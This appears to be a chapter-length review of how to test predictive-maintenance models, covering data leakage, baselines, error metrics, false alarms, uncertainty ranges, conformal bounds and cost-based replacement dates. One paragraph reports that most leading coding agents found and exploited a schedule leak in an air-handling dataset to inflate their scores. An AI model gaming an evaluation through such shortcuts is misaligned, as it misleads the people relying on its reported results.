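### A test procedure

For a model that predicts gearbox failures, a sound test would go like this:

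1. Write down the decision the model will serve, what counts as failure and how large an error is tolerable. If a new gearbox takes six weeks to arrive, a forecast that becomes accurate in the last week is no use.
2. Assign whole machines to the training, validation or test set, and only then cut their records into windows.
3. Calculate every average, scale and filter setting from the training machines alone.
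4. Test on later dates than the training data cover, and on loads and faults that the training data lack.
5. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and with different machines held back.
6. Run simple methods on the same test machines, including one that knows only the machine's age.
7. Use the test set once, after making every other choice.

### How overlapping windows leak

Skipping the second step causes the best-known form of *data leakage*, in which test data overlap or closely resemble training data and make a model look better than it is. Suppose an engine fails at cycle 200. The window covering cycles 101 to 130 is labeled 70, the number of cycles left before failure, and the next window, covering cycles 102 to 131, is labeled 69. If a researcher shuffles all the windows and puts 70 percent of them in the training set, a test window has a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3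 × 0.3) of having at least one immediate neighbor there. A program could copy that neighbor's label and be wrong by a single cycle without learning anything about wear, but this method would fail on a new engine.

Shamim and colleagues measured this effect on one of the Cincinnati bearing tests. The network's task was to identify which stage of the test a window came from. They used the same data and network design throughout but changed how they divided the data.

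| How they divided the data | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Shuffle single rows, then build windows | 21.7% (one run) |
| Build overlapping windows, then shuffle them | 99.9% |
| Cut the record into 16 pieces, then build windows inside each | 13.0% (0 to 65%) |
| Cut the record into 44 pieces, then build windows inside each | 30.0% (20 to 60%) |

Shuffling single rows destroys the order of events, so each window combines unrelated moments. With 16 pieces, some stages were missing from the validation or test data. Shamim and colleagues consider only the last method valid. Its average of 30 percent is about what guessing would give, so the 99.9 percent came almost entirely from neighboring windows. The study uses three datasets, but this comparison covers only the bearing.

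Cutting the record into pieces ensures that no row appears in both the training and test sets, but data from the same machine can still appear in both. The bearing data come from a single test, so both sets have to come from the same run.

The jet engines had the same problem, although there were 100 of them. The researchers cut 20,631 rows of C-MAPSS data into 137 pieces of about 150 rows. An average engine lasted 206 cycles, so most cuts fell partway through an engine's life. The published counts also suggest that the cuts ignored the boundaries between engines, because the 2,520 test windows make exactly 21 pieces of 120 windows each and the 11,400 original training windows make exactly 95. If so, some windows must have run from the last cycles of a failed engine into the first cycles of the next. With 95 of the 137 pieces in training, about nine in ten test pieces would have shared an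 engine with a training piece.

The network's 84 percent accuracy on these engines therefore shows that it can fill in missing stretches of an engine's data after training on other parts of the same record. It has not been shown to be as accurate on a new engine.

Some evidence suggests that the inflation may be modest here. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) divided the same 100 engines into five groups and tested each group with models fitted to the other four, so no engine was used for both fitting and testing. The models had to give higher scores to windows with 30 or fewer cycles left. A small neural network reached an *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) of 95.7 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen window of this kind scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier one. Guessing gives 50 percent, so late wear in this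 simulation is easy to recognize on unfamiliar engines. But this task was easier than sorting engines into four stages, and the 84 percent could be confirmed only by repeating that sorting on engines left out of the fitting.

### Testing on familiar bearings

Data can leak even when no windows overlap, because each machine has its own quirks. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) studied this leakage in bearing diagnosis, not in predicting remaining useful life (RUL).

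Earlier researchers had seen accuracy fall from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they moved some bearings out of the training set to test on them. The old score may have been inflated, or the new model may have been worse because it learned from fewer bearings. To separate these effects, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over fault types, for networks that received the vibration as a frequency spectrum.

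| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in another condition | End of the training recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Case Western Reserve | 64.3% | 99.96% | 100% |

On the Paderborn and Case Western data, the test in the middle column mostly measured whether the network recognized the bearing, even though the load or speed was new. The gap is smaller for Ottawa partly because, in that test, only the recordings of severe damage came from bearings also used in training.

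The researchers also looked at 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Eight split their data into training and test sets at random, nine split it by operating condition or a similar setting, and one did not explain its method. None reported keeping each bearing's data in only one of the two sets. Sixteen of the 18 reported results of 98 percent or better.

Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues showed this with 48 simulated bearings. Three features in the data indicated a fault, and 48 others only identified the bearing. Random noise limited accuracy without leakage to 90.3 percent. When the test data came from the same bearings as the training data, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored above this limit and seemed better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was better whenever training included four or more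 bearings.

These experiments don't measure how much leakage inflates published RUL results. The same mechanism should apply to RUL prediction, since a network that can identify an engine can also memorize roughly when that engine failed, but someone would have to repeat the fixed-model test on RUL to measure the effect.

### Leaks that a split by machine misses

One dataset that Chen and colleagues gave to coding agents came from air-handling units, which ventilate buildings. The people who collected it had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule, so the date and time alone revealed when a fault was present. Most of the leading agents found and used this pattern. Holding back whole units for testing did not expose the problem, because those units followed the same schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about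 18 or less.

In a wind-turbine dataset, the length of a record revealed whether the case was abnormal. A tester can check for this kind of flaw by trying to predict which cases are abnormal from dates, record lengths and unit numbers, without sensor readings. If that works, the dataset needs repair before anyone tests a model on it.

Preparing the data can also leak information. Suppose a developer rescales each sensor's readings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the highest reading comes from the last hours of a test machine, the scale contains information about that machine's failure. Henry and colleagues introduced a subtler leak by taking each engine's normal readings from the first fifth of its total life, which means 12 flights for an engine that will last 60 and 20 for one that will last 100. They recommend using a fixed number of early flights instead, but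 have not recalculated their results that way.

Developers also leak information when they use test results to choose a model. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) proposed a standard test for RUL models that uses only the cruise part of each flight. They trained each network for 50 passes through the data and reported the lowest test error from any pass. In operation nobody knows which pass will be best, so these errors are probably too low. They could have avoided this by using separate validation engines to choose the pass.

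### Later dates and unfamiliar faults

Equipment changes over time as sensors drift and operators use it differently. To allow for this, El-Ghoussani and colleagues trained on the earliest 85% of their records from Nokia devices and tested on the latest 15%. This is closer to real use than a random split. But it doesn't show how a model handles a new device unless the tester also keeps some devices out of the training data entirely.

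The labels need the same cutoff date as the readings. If training data end on 30 June and a machine fails on 29 August, its last June reading would normally get the label "60 days left". Nobody knew that in June, so a realistic test would treat the record as censored on 30 June.

Testers also need to try conditions that the training data lack. Henry and colleagues' model had an average error of 11.68 cycles on new engines, and 12.20 when they also withheld the engines' entire dataset from training, which usually removed that type of fault too. The difference is small, but the model handles fan faults badly, and an airline that saw only the averages would not know this.

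### Repeats and simple baselines

A neural network's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers it starts from. In the engine study by Shamim and colleagues, an ordinary recurrent network averaged 82.05 percent accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.43 points. Their own more complicated network averaged about two points higher. With only one run of each, the ordinary network could easily have scored higher.

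Repeating the training on the same data split measures only how much the results vary by chance in training. Chance in which machines are chosen for testing can matter more, especially when there are few of them. Vieira and colleagues therefore repeated their main tests on 100 different splits. Wen and Chen estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole engines. Windows from the same engine are not independent, so resampling windows would have made the results look far too certain.

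The simplest useful baseline for an RUL model uses only the machine's age. Suppose the training engines lasted 190, 200 and 210 flights. At flight 150 they had 40, 50 and 60 left, so the baseline predicts 50 for any engine at that age. If a new engine's life falls in the same range, this prediction is off by at most 10 flights, without any sensor data. A network with an average error of 10 flights on such a fleet may have learned nothing about wear. Henry and colleagues, who kept age out of their model, don't report how accurate predictions from age alone would have been.

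Cheng and Miao did not include an even simpler baseline, which always predicts the average, but their results allow a rough estimate of its error. On DS04, a set of simulated engines, they capped RUL at 43 flights. If engines last about 80 flights, always predicting the average would give an error of about 14. Two of their four networks had errors of 13.97 and 13.90, with almost no variation between runs, so these two had probably learned to give nearly the same answer every time. The best network's error was 4.72, so the readings did contain useful information.

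Simple methods sometimes match complex ones. Wen and Chen's small neural network scored 95.7 percent, while Isolation Forest, a 2008 method that flags readings unlike the rest, scored 95.2 percent. A time-series foundation model scored only 73.1 percent, but Wen and Chen had not adapted it to the engines. In Vieira and colleagues' tests on unseen bearings, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better than the deep network on two datasets and worse on the other two.

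### What an average error hides

Let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true one. A positive d is a late prediction. Most papers report the *root mean square error* (RMSE):

RMSE = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Squaring removes the sign, so 20 cycles early counts the same as 20 cycles late. The *asymmetric score* that researchers use with C-MAPSS treats them differently. For each engine it is

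- e^(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early
- e^(d/10) − 1 if it is late

Lower scores are better, and a prediction 20 cycles early scores about 3.7, while one 20 cycles late scores about 6.4. Papers usually add the scores of all test cases, so totals from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

Suppose three models each predict the remaining life of four engines that have 60 cycles left:

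| Model | Errors (cycles) | RMSE | Average size of error | Average score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −20, −20, −20, −20 | 20 | 20 | 3.7 |
| B | +20, +20, +20, +20 | 20 | 20 | 6.4 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, +40 | 20 | 10 | 13.4 |

All three models have the same RMSE. If mechanics replace each engine 10 cycles before its predicted failure, no engines fail under model A, all four fail under B, and one fails under C. If they allow 25 cycles instead, no engines fail under B, but one still fails under C. An occasional large error like C's is harder to correct than a steady bias like B's, which is easy to correct once someone has noticed it.

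The asymmetric score ranks C last, which suits a cautious operator, but its constants are only a convention. It penalizes a prediction 20 cycles late 1.7 times as much as one 20 cycles early, but an engine failure in flight is far more than 1.7 times as bad as an early overhaul. A single prediction 60 cycles late scores 402, as much as 63 predictions that are each 20 cycles late, so one engine can determine which model ranks first. Testers should therefore publish the individual errors, or at least the share of late predictions and the largest late error.

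None of these measures shows when in a machine's life the errors occur. An error of 30 hours matters little with 400 hours left, but it can be disastrous with 20 left. Two other measures take this into account. The *prognostic horizon* is the time left before failure when predictions first come within a fixed error and stay there. The *alpha-lambda test* checks whether the error at a chosen moment is within a set percentage of the true remaining life. Alpha is that percentage, and lambda is the chosen moment, expressed as a fraction of the time from the first prediction to the failure.

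Here is an example for one bearing, with a fixed limit of 50 hours and an alpha of 20 percent:

| True hours left | Predicted hours left | Lambda | Within 50 hours | Within 20 percent |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 0 | No | No |
| 300 | 380 | 0.25 | No | No |
| 200 | 230 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 125 | 0.75 | Yes | No |

The forecasts become good enough 200 hours before failure (the prognostic horizon), which is too late if a new bearing takes 250 hours to arrive. They pass the alpha-lambda test halfway to failure but fail it three-quarters of the way there. Their error shrinks from 30 to 25 hours between those points, but the allowed error shrinks faster. If a forecast is given as a range, testers also need to check how often the range contains the true value.

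Both measures require records that continue until failure, so a tester using C-MAPSS would have to hold back some of the complete training records instead of using the official test records. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025) warns against judging a health indicator by *prognosability*, which measures how similar its values are when different machines fail. Indicators often score around 0.99 on this measure and still give poor RUL predictions.

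### Why most alarms can be false

Accuracy is an especially misleading measure for the many systems that give an alarm instead of a number. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, and 10 are about to fail. Its model detects 90 percent of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| About to fail | 9 | 1 |
| Not about to fail | about 50 | about 940 |

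Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15 percent, are right. The model is 95 percent accurate overall, which is less than the 99 percent a program would achieve by never raising an alarm. To make half the alarms right, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent without missing more failures. If it repeats the check every week, each check may also produce a new batch of false alarms.

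Test datasets usually contain a far larger share of failing machines than a real fleet, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. In Wen and Chen's test, about 17 percent of the windows came from engines with 30 or fewer cycles left. Their small network caught 82 percent of these, and 78 percent of its alarms were right. These figures imply false alarms on about 5 percent of the other windows. At the same rates, about 14 percent of alarms would be right in a fleet where only 1 percent of engines were that close to failure. The true share might be somewhat higher, because some of the false alarms probably came from engines with slightly more than 30 cycles left, and a fleet of newer engines would have fewer engines in that range.

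Bearing diagnosis can perform much worse. When Vieira and colleagues set their Paderborn model to detect 90 percent of inner-ring faults on unseen bearings, it raised false alarms on 24 percent of the recordings without such a fault. At those rates, the company's fleet would have about 238 false alarms for every 9 correct ones.

### Which published results hold up

Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rebuild methods from the published papers describing them. When it followed each paper's own test rules, it came close to the reported numbers in eight of 14 attempts. Changing those rules made a large difference to the results.

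On the hardest C-MAPSS subset, papers usually cap the true remaining life of the test engines at 125 cycles before they calculate the error. With this cap, three of four methods came close to their published errors, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When Astra built the same four methods to predict the uncapped remaining life, they were wrong by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. They were still wrong by 25 to 34 cycles on engines with less than 125 cycles left, so the cap does more than hide errors in early life.

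Cheng and Miao's results also depend on the cap. When they lowered it by about a quarter, their best network's average error fell by about a third, from 4.6 to 3.0 flights. Of 15 earlier N-CMAPSS studies in their comparison, 11 don't report their cap, so readers can't tell which of those models is the most accurate.

The published accuracies of three methods for diagnosing faults in the Paderborn bearings were 99.7 to 99.9 percent. Astra's versions reached 58 to 67 percent on bearings kept out of training, and all three misclassified the inner-ring fault as an outer-ring one. Chen and colleagues could not get the original data splits, so they can't be certain that training data leaked into the published tests. But their result agrees with Vieira and colleagues' experiment on the same bearings.

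More modest results are better supported. Vieira and colleagues' network recognized inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults on unseen Ottawa bearings with false-alarm rates of 7 to 9 percent at 90 percent detection, but the rate for cage faults was 46 percent. On simulated engines, Wen and Chen's models recognized when unseen engines were in their last 30 cycles, and Henry and colleagues' model predicted capped RUL with an error of 11.51 cycles on the official test engines. That error figure is probably a little optimistic because they chose the model's sensors using engines from the same fleet.

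A low error on simulated engines is weak evidence about real ones. Every engine in the N-CMAPSS dataset has at least one part that is wearing out, so the data can't be used to measure how often a model would raise an alarm about a healthy engine. A few dozen test engines are also far too few to support a safety claim. The simulator makes damage grow by one formula, e^(at^b) − 1, where t is time and a and b vary only within narrow ranges. Training and test engines both follow this formula, so a model can do well on the test by learning it, even if real engines wear out differently.

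## Turning an uncertain prediction into a maintenance date

Even a model that passes a sound test makes errors, and a planner has to allow for them when choosing a maintenance date. If a pump's predicted remaining life is 60 days, waiting until day 60 to replace it would be a mistake, because about half of such pumps would have failed by then. How much earlier to act depends on how wrong the prediction could be and what a failure would cost. Yet Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that a significant portion of machine-learning studies of prognostics do not report how uncertain their predictions are.

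### Where the uncertainty comes from

The error in a predicted life has four main sources. The table gives each one an invented standard deviation for the pump.

| Source | Standard deviation | What reduces it |
|---|---:|---|
| Measurement: noisy or inaccurate sensors | 4 days | Repeated readings, better sensors |
| Model: too few failure records, or the wrong kind of formula | 8 days | More failure records, a better model |
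| Unit-to-unit variation: similar pumps wear at different rates | 8 days | More readings from this pump |
| Future use: nobody knows how hard the pump will work | 16 days | A fixed operating plan |

If these errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(4² + 8² + 8² + 16²) = 20 days. Collecting enough failure records to remove all the model uncertainty would lower it only to 18.3 days. Fixing the pump's workload for the next two months would lower it to 12 days without any new data.

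Records from other pumps can show how much pumps differ, but it takes this pump's own readings to reduce the uncertainty about how long it will last, because they gradually show whether it is wearing quickly or slowly. Repeated readings average out random noise, but they don't correct a sensor that always reads too high.

Researchers usually work with only two categories of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise and natural variation, which a model can describe but not remove. Basora, Viens and colleagues estimated both for simulated jet engines in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023). In the two engines they show, aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic uncertainty, and it shrank as failure approached. This suggests that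 more training data would help little, but the same models were overconfident about engines unlike those in training, so they may have underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

### How models produce a range

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. It is *calibrated* if it contains the true value that often, and *sharp* if it is narrow. A range from 0 to 10,000 days would contain nearly every pump's remaining life, but it would be too wide to use for planning maintenance.

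An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network outputs a predicted life and an estimate of the spread around it. Suppose five networks predict 52, 56, 60, 64 and 68 days, each with a standard deviation of 8 days. The combined prediction is the average, 60 days. The combined variance is the average of the networks' own variances (64) plus the variance of their predictions (32), which gives 96, or a standard deviation of 9.8 days. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from about 41 to 79 days.

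A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The program draws many sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and combines the results as in an ensemble. *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates this with less computation by switching off random parts of a single network for each prediction.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over curves that relate readings to remaining life. Near the training data, only curves that pass close to the known points are likely, so the range of likely predictions is narrow. Farther away, the likely curves spread apart and the range widens. How fast it widens depends on the *kernel*, a formula the developer chooses. A *deep Gaussian process* feeds the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes into another, so it can represent more complicated relationships.

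*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including the C-MAPSS engines. Each method produced a range meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The researchers tested each method under conditions like those in the training data and again under conditions missing from it, such as a new engine fault or a higher ship speed. The table gives averages for four of the methods. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the range, and width is the size of the range as a percentage of the full span of true values.

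| Lawal and colleagues | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, new conditions | Width, new conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 41% |

Under new conditions, coverage for all four methods fell far short of 95 percent. The Gaussian process had the highest coverage partly because its ranges were so wide. In one dataset, the task was to estimate compressor wear in a ship's gas turbine at speeds above any in the training data. With one common kernel, the Gaussian process's ranges contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole span of true values. When the researchers chose the kernel by tuning on the training data, coverage fell to 80 percent.

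Results for the same method also differ between studies. In *Predictive Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification of Fatigue Life in Metal Alloys* (2025), an ensemble's predicted ranges contained only 47 percent of the measured fatigue lives, while a Gaussian process's ranges contained 96 percent but were three times as wide.

For jet engines, predicted ranges can contain the true remaining life about as often as they should when the test engines resemble the training engines. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports that its 95 percent ranges on C-MAPSS contained 93.5 to 95.2 percent of true values. Basora and colleagues trained on 33 engines from N-CMAPSS and tested on 21 others. Their ensemble's predictions had a typical standard deviation of 10.7 flights, compared with 8.7 for a single network that estimated its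 own uncertainty. The single network was also slightly better calibrated, so the extra work of an ensemble brought no clear benefit.

Three of those 21 engines wore in ways that went beyond anything in the training data. Predictions for these engines should have had higher uncertainty estimates, but every method gave slightly lower ones than usual, and the errors were large. The researchers had tuned the models on windows picked at random from the training engines, which is a form of the leakage described earlier and may have added to the overconfidence.

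Prediction ranges do sometimes widen when an engine differs from those in the training data, as they should. *Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictor* (2021) trained a variant of the deep Gaussian process on six engines. The model gave wider ranges for a test engine whose flights were shorter and lower than theirs, though only late in that engine's life. This is only one engine, and its flights were visibly different. An unfamiliar kind of wear may produce familiar-looking readings, in which case the range might not widen.

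Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, try to make the predicted range widen reliably when bearing readings are unlike the training data. An ordinary network can turn very different readings into similar internal features, so the range can stay narrow even for unfamiliar readings. They limit how much each layer can shrink or stretch the distance between inputs. In one version, they put a Gaussian process on top of the network so that readings far from the training data produce wide ranges.

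### A lower bound from past errors

A planner mostly needs one end of the range, the earliest plausible failure. *Conformal prediction* sets it from the errors that a model has made on other units, without assuming that those errors follow a normal distribution. It requires *calibration units*, which ran to failure but played no part in training. With 99 such pumps, the steps are:

1. Make one prediction for each pump and subtract its true remaining life. A positive difference is a late prediction.
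2. Sort the 99 differences from smallest to largest and take the 95th.
3. Subtract that value from the new pump's prediction.

If the 95th difference is 18 days and the new prediction is 60 days, the lower bound is 42 days.

The new pump will fail before day 42 only if its prediction is late by more than 18 days. Suppose the pump is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. If all 100 differences are ranked, the new pump's difference is then equally likely to be in any position. Only five positions are above the 95th difference, so the chance of a failure before day 42 is at most 5 percent. This holds for any model, although a poor model requires a larger value to be subtracted from its prediction.

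For n calibration units and an allowed error share of α, the value to take from the sorted list is at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (2026) uses the same formula for ranges around predicted battery health. A 95 percent bound requires at least 19 units, because with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list. A 99 percent bound requires at least 99 units, and a 99.9 percent bound at least 999.

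The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 pumps that the developer might have had. With any one set, the true coverage will usually be between 91 and 98 percent. Measuring coverage on a small test set adds further uncertainty. For example, *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports coverage of 95.24 percent, with a confidence interval from 88 to 99 percent.

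The guarantee also applies to only one prediction per pump. If a planner recalculates the bound every day and always acts on the latest one, each recalculation is another chance for the prediction to be late, so the total risk can exceed 5 percent. Calibration should match how the predictions will be used, for example by taking each pump's prediction on the day the pump first crosses an alarm level.

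Ninety-nine windows from one pump can't replace data from 99 pumps. If that pump wears unusually fast, the model will predict failure too late in nearly all its windows, so they provide little more information than a single error would. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of a related mistake on C-MAPSS. They calibrated conformal methods first on whole engines kept out of training, then on randomly chosen rows, which allowed the same engine to supply both training and calibration data. The second approach produced ranges that were too narrow because a model makes smaller errors on engines it has trained on.

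With the simplest conformal method, coverage on new engines fell from 96 to 90 percent, and from 90 to 78 percent in the worst-covered band of remaining life. The predicted ranges narrowed from about 82 cycles to 62. Even the ranges that contained the true remaining life were of limited use, because the researchers had capped remaining life at 125 cycles and a 62-cycle range spans about half of that.

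### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the new machine works under different conditions from the calibration units. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that even a change in the mix of conditions is enough. Suppose 90 percent of the calibration pumps move clean water and 10 percent move gritty water. The bound holds for 97 percent of the clean-water pumps and 77 percent of the others, or 95 percent overall. If the company then uses half its pumps for gritty water, coverage drops to 87 percent, although neither kind of pump has changed.

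Coverage can fall much further when conditions are entirely new. Lawal and colleagues tested methods on five datasets in which the test conditions lay outside the training range. The 11 methods that always gave a range covered the true value 46 percent of the time on average. In a dataset on heating buildings, conformal methods based on decision trees covered it 3 or 4 percent of the time, because their predictions stayed flat while the true values kept rising.

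A new engine fault did less harm to coverage. The researchers calibrated on C-MAPSS engines with a compressor fault and tested on a group in which some engines had a fan fault instead. The simplest conformal method's intervals still contained the true value 94 percent of the time. That average includes engines with the compressor fault, so coverage may be worse for those with the fan fault.

The size of the drop in coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 percent on some tasks and by more than 70 percent on others. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but the strength of the signal was almost no help in predicting how far coverage would fall. A maintenance team that monitors for changed conditions would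 face the same difficulty.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration units that resemble the new unit, and gives no finite range when too few of them do. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, it gave no finite range for 37 percent of the cases in the new engine group, and its ranges contained the true value in 97 percent of the rest. On the five datasets outside the training range, it gave no finite range 98 percent of the time. When this happens, a planner can return to the ordinary inspection schedule. But the method compares only readings, so it can't detect when the same readings start to mean a shorter life.

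Other methods adjust the range as new outcomes arrive. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), these methods can handle arbitrary changes but guarantee coverage only on average over all predictions. In maintenance, outcomes arrive slowly or never, because mechanics remove most parts before they fail. The average also doesn't guarantee coverage for the particular machine a planner is scheduling.

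### The cheapest replacement date

Choosing a maintenance date requires cost estimates as well as a range of possible outcomes. Suppose a planned replacement of the pump costs $40,000 and a failure costs $130,000, so the extra cost of failure, K, is $90,000. If new pumps last 400 days on average, each day of pump life is worth v = $40,000/400 = $100.

Let T be the pump's remaining life, f(t) its probability density and S(t) the chance that the pump is still working on day t. If the planner books the replacement for day t, the expected cost is

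C(t) = $40,000 + K(1 − S(t)) + v × E[max(T − t, 0)]

The first term is the cost of the planned replacement, which the company pays whether or not the equipment fails. The second is the extra cost of a failure multiplied by the probability of failure, and the third is the value of the remaining useful life lost by replacing the equipment early. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formula of this form.

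Waiting slightly longer raises the second term at the rate K f(t) and lowers the third at the rate v S(t). The cost is lowest where these are equal:

f(t)/S(t) = v/K

The left side is the failure rate on day t for a pump that has survived until then. For this pump, the right side is 100/90,000, or about 0.0011 per day, so the planner should replace the pump when its chance of failing within the next day reaches about 1 in 900.

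Suppose the remaining life follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 days. With a standard deviation of 10 days, the failure rate reaches 1 in 900 on day 33, about 2.68 standard deviations before the mean. With a standard deviation of 20 days, it reaches that rate on day 12, 2.41 standard deviations before the mean. The table shows the expected cost on top of the $40,000 for a pump that is working today.

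| Replacement day | Standard deviation 10 days | Standard deviation 20 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | $4,800 | **$5,400** |
| 33 | **$3,000** | $10,600 |
| 45 | $7,500 | $22,100 |
| 60 | $45,400 | $45,700 |

Halving the standard deviation from 20 days to 10 therefore saves about $2,400 per pump, even though the predicted life is the same. In the earlier example, the operator who fixed the workload and cut the standard deviation to 12 days could wait until day 29.

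Underestimating the uncertainty in a prediction costs more than overestimating it. A planner who believes the standard deviation is 10 days when it is really 20 will schedule maintenance for day 33 and pay $5,200 more than necessary. Believing it is 20 days when it is really 10 costs an extra $1,800.

The best date is also much earlier than a 95 percent lower bound. With a standard deviation of 10 days, that bound is day 44, and replacing the pump then would cost about twice as much as on day 33. The chance of a failure before day 33 is only 0.35 percent, and a conformal bound at that level would require nearly 300 calibration pumps. *Dynamic predictive maintenance* (Mitici, de Pater and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for simulated engines, where the best replacement time was close to the lower end of the 99 percent interval, which would be day 34 for the pump.

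These dates assume that the planner knows the costs and can replace the pump on any day, and that the failure rate rises with time. With a constant failure rate, the planner should replace the pump immediately if the rate is above v/K, or let it run until it fails if the rate is below v/K.

The normal distribution is a risky assumption because the date depends on its tail, where developers have the least data. A small share of pumps with a fault the model can't detect can affect the date more than the standard deviation of the predictions for the other pumps. Suppose 10 percent of pumps have such a fault and are equally likely to fail on any of the next 60 days. This fault alone produces a failure rate of 0.1/60, or 1 in 600 per day. That is above the threshold of 1 in 900, so the cheapest choice is to replace the pump today. The same is true for any share above about 1 in 15.

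The calculation also ignores future readings, so the planner should repeat it after each new prediction. A pump due for replacement on day 12 may get a later date if new readings narrow the range.

### Parts, shutdowns and shared repairs

Planners can rarely schedule maintenance for any day they like. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 days and the supplier needs 42 days to deliver a new pump, so the old one can't be replaced on day 33. The company could stop the old pump on day 33 and lose nine days of production, which would cost $18,000 at $2,000 a day. Running it until day 42 instead would raise the chance of failure from 0.35 to 3.6 percent and add about $2,900 in expected failure cost. This is much cheaper, provided that a failure would hurt nobody.

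The decisions of when to order a part and when to replace it must be coordinated. Kamariotis and colleagues tested a simple policy on C-MAPSS engines with a delivery time of 20 flights. The policy orders a replacement when the probability of failure within the delivery time plus one planning step exceeds a limit. For one engine, it placed the order at flight 170 and removed the engine at flight 180, ten flights before the new one would arrive. The removal rule ignored whether the replacement was in stock, and the resulting idle time cost as much as the replacement itself.

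If a factory stops only on certain dates, the planner should calculate the expected cost for each one. For the pump, the expected cost is $4,003 for a shutdown on day 20 and $4,056 for one on day 40, which are nearly the same. The chance that the pump fails before the shutdown is 0.003 percent for day 20 and 2.3 percent for day 40, so a cautious planner would choose day 20.

Grouping repairs can also justify an early replacement. Suppose technicians will already have the production line open on day 25. Replacing the pump then instead of on day 33 adds about $500 to its expected cost, but if sharing the preparation saves $1,500, the company gains $1,000 overall.

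Predictions change with each new reading, and a workshop can't rearrange its schedule every time. In *Alarm-based predictive maintenance scheduling for aircraft engines*, de Pater, Reijns and Mitici (2022) update the predictions regularly but plan maintenance for an engine only after the trend in its predictions triggers an alarm. The method is designed for a whole fleet and allows for imperfect predictions. *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics* instead trains a program to plan maintenance using the full distribution of remaining life, estimated by a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout.

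### Judging a predictor by its maintenance cost

Error scores treat all predictions as equally important, but most of them don't affect any decision. Kamariotis and colleagues therefore judge a predictor by the cost of the decisions that follow from it. They calculate R, the average maintenance cost per replacement divided by the average time in service, and compare it with the value for a planner who knows every failure time:

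M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect

An M of zero means the predictor is as good as perfect foresight. An M of 10 percent means maintenance costs 10 percent more per flight than it would with perfect foresight.

The researchers trained four models on 80 C-MAPSS engines and tested them on 20 others. The planner could replace an engine every ten flights, and a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement. With a long short-term memory network and a simple probability threshold, M was 1.62 percent. With a policy based on the full distribution of remaining life, similar to the pump calculation, M was 4.76 percent. Neither policy let an engine fail. M differed because the second policy replaced 13 of the 20 engines ten flights earlier.

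This is weak evidence that the simple policy is better. One failure among the 20 engines would have raised its M from 1.62 percent to about 47 percent. Even with no failures in 20 engines, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent. The researchers also warn that 20 engines leave a lot of statistical uncertainty.

The threshold is also hard to choose. An earlier study had set it at the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. For the pump this would be 40,000/130,000, or 31 percent. With that threshold, a planner who decided every ten days would keep the pump until day 50, with a 16 percent chance that it failed before then. Kamariotis and colleagues point out that the ratio does not account for what happens after the next decision, and they tuned the threshold on the training engines instead.

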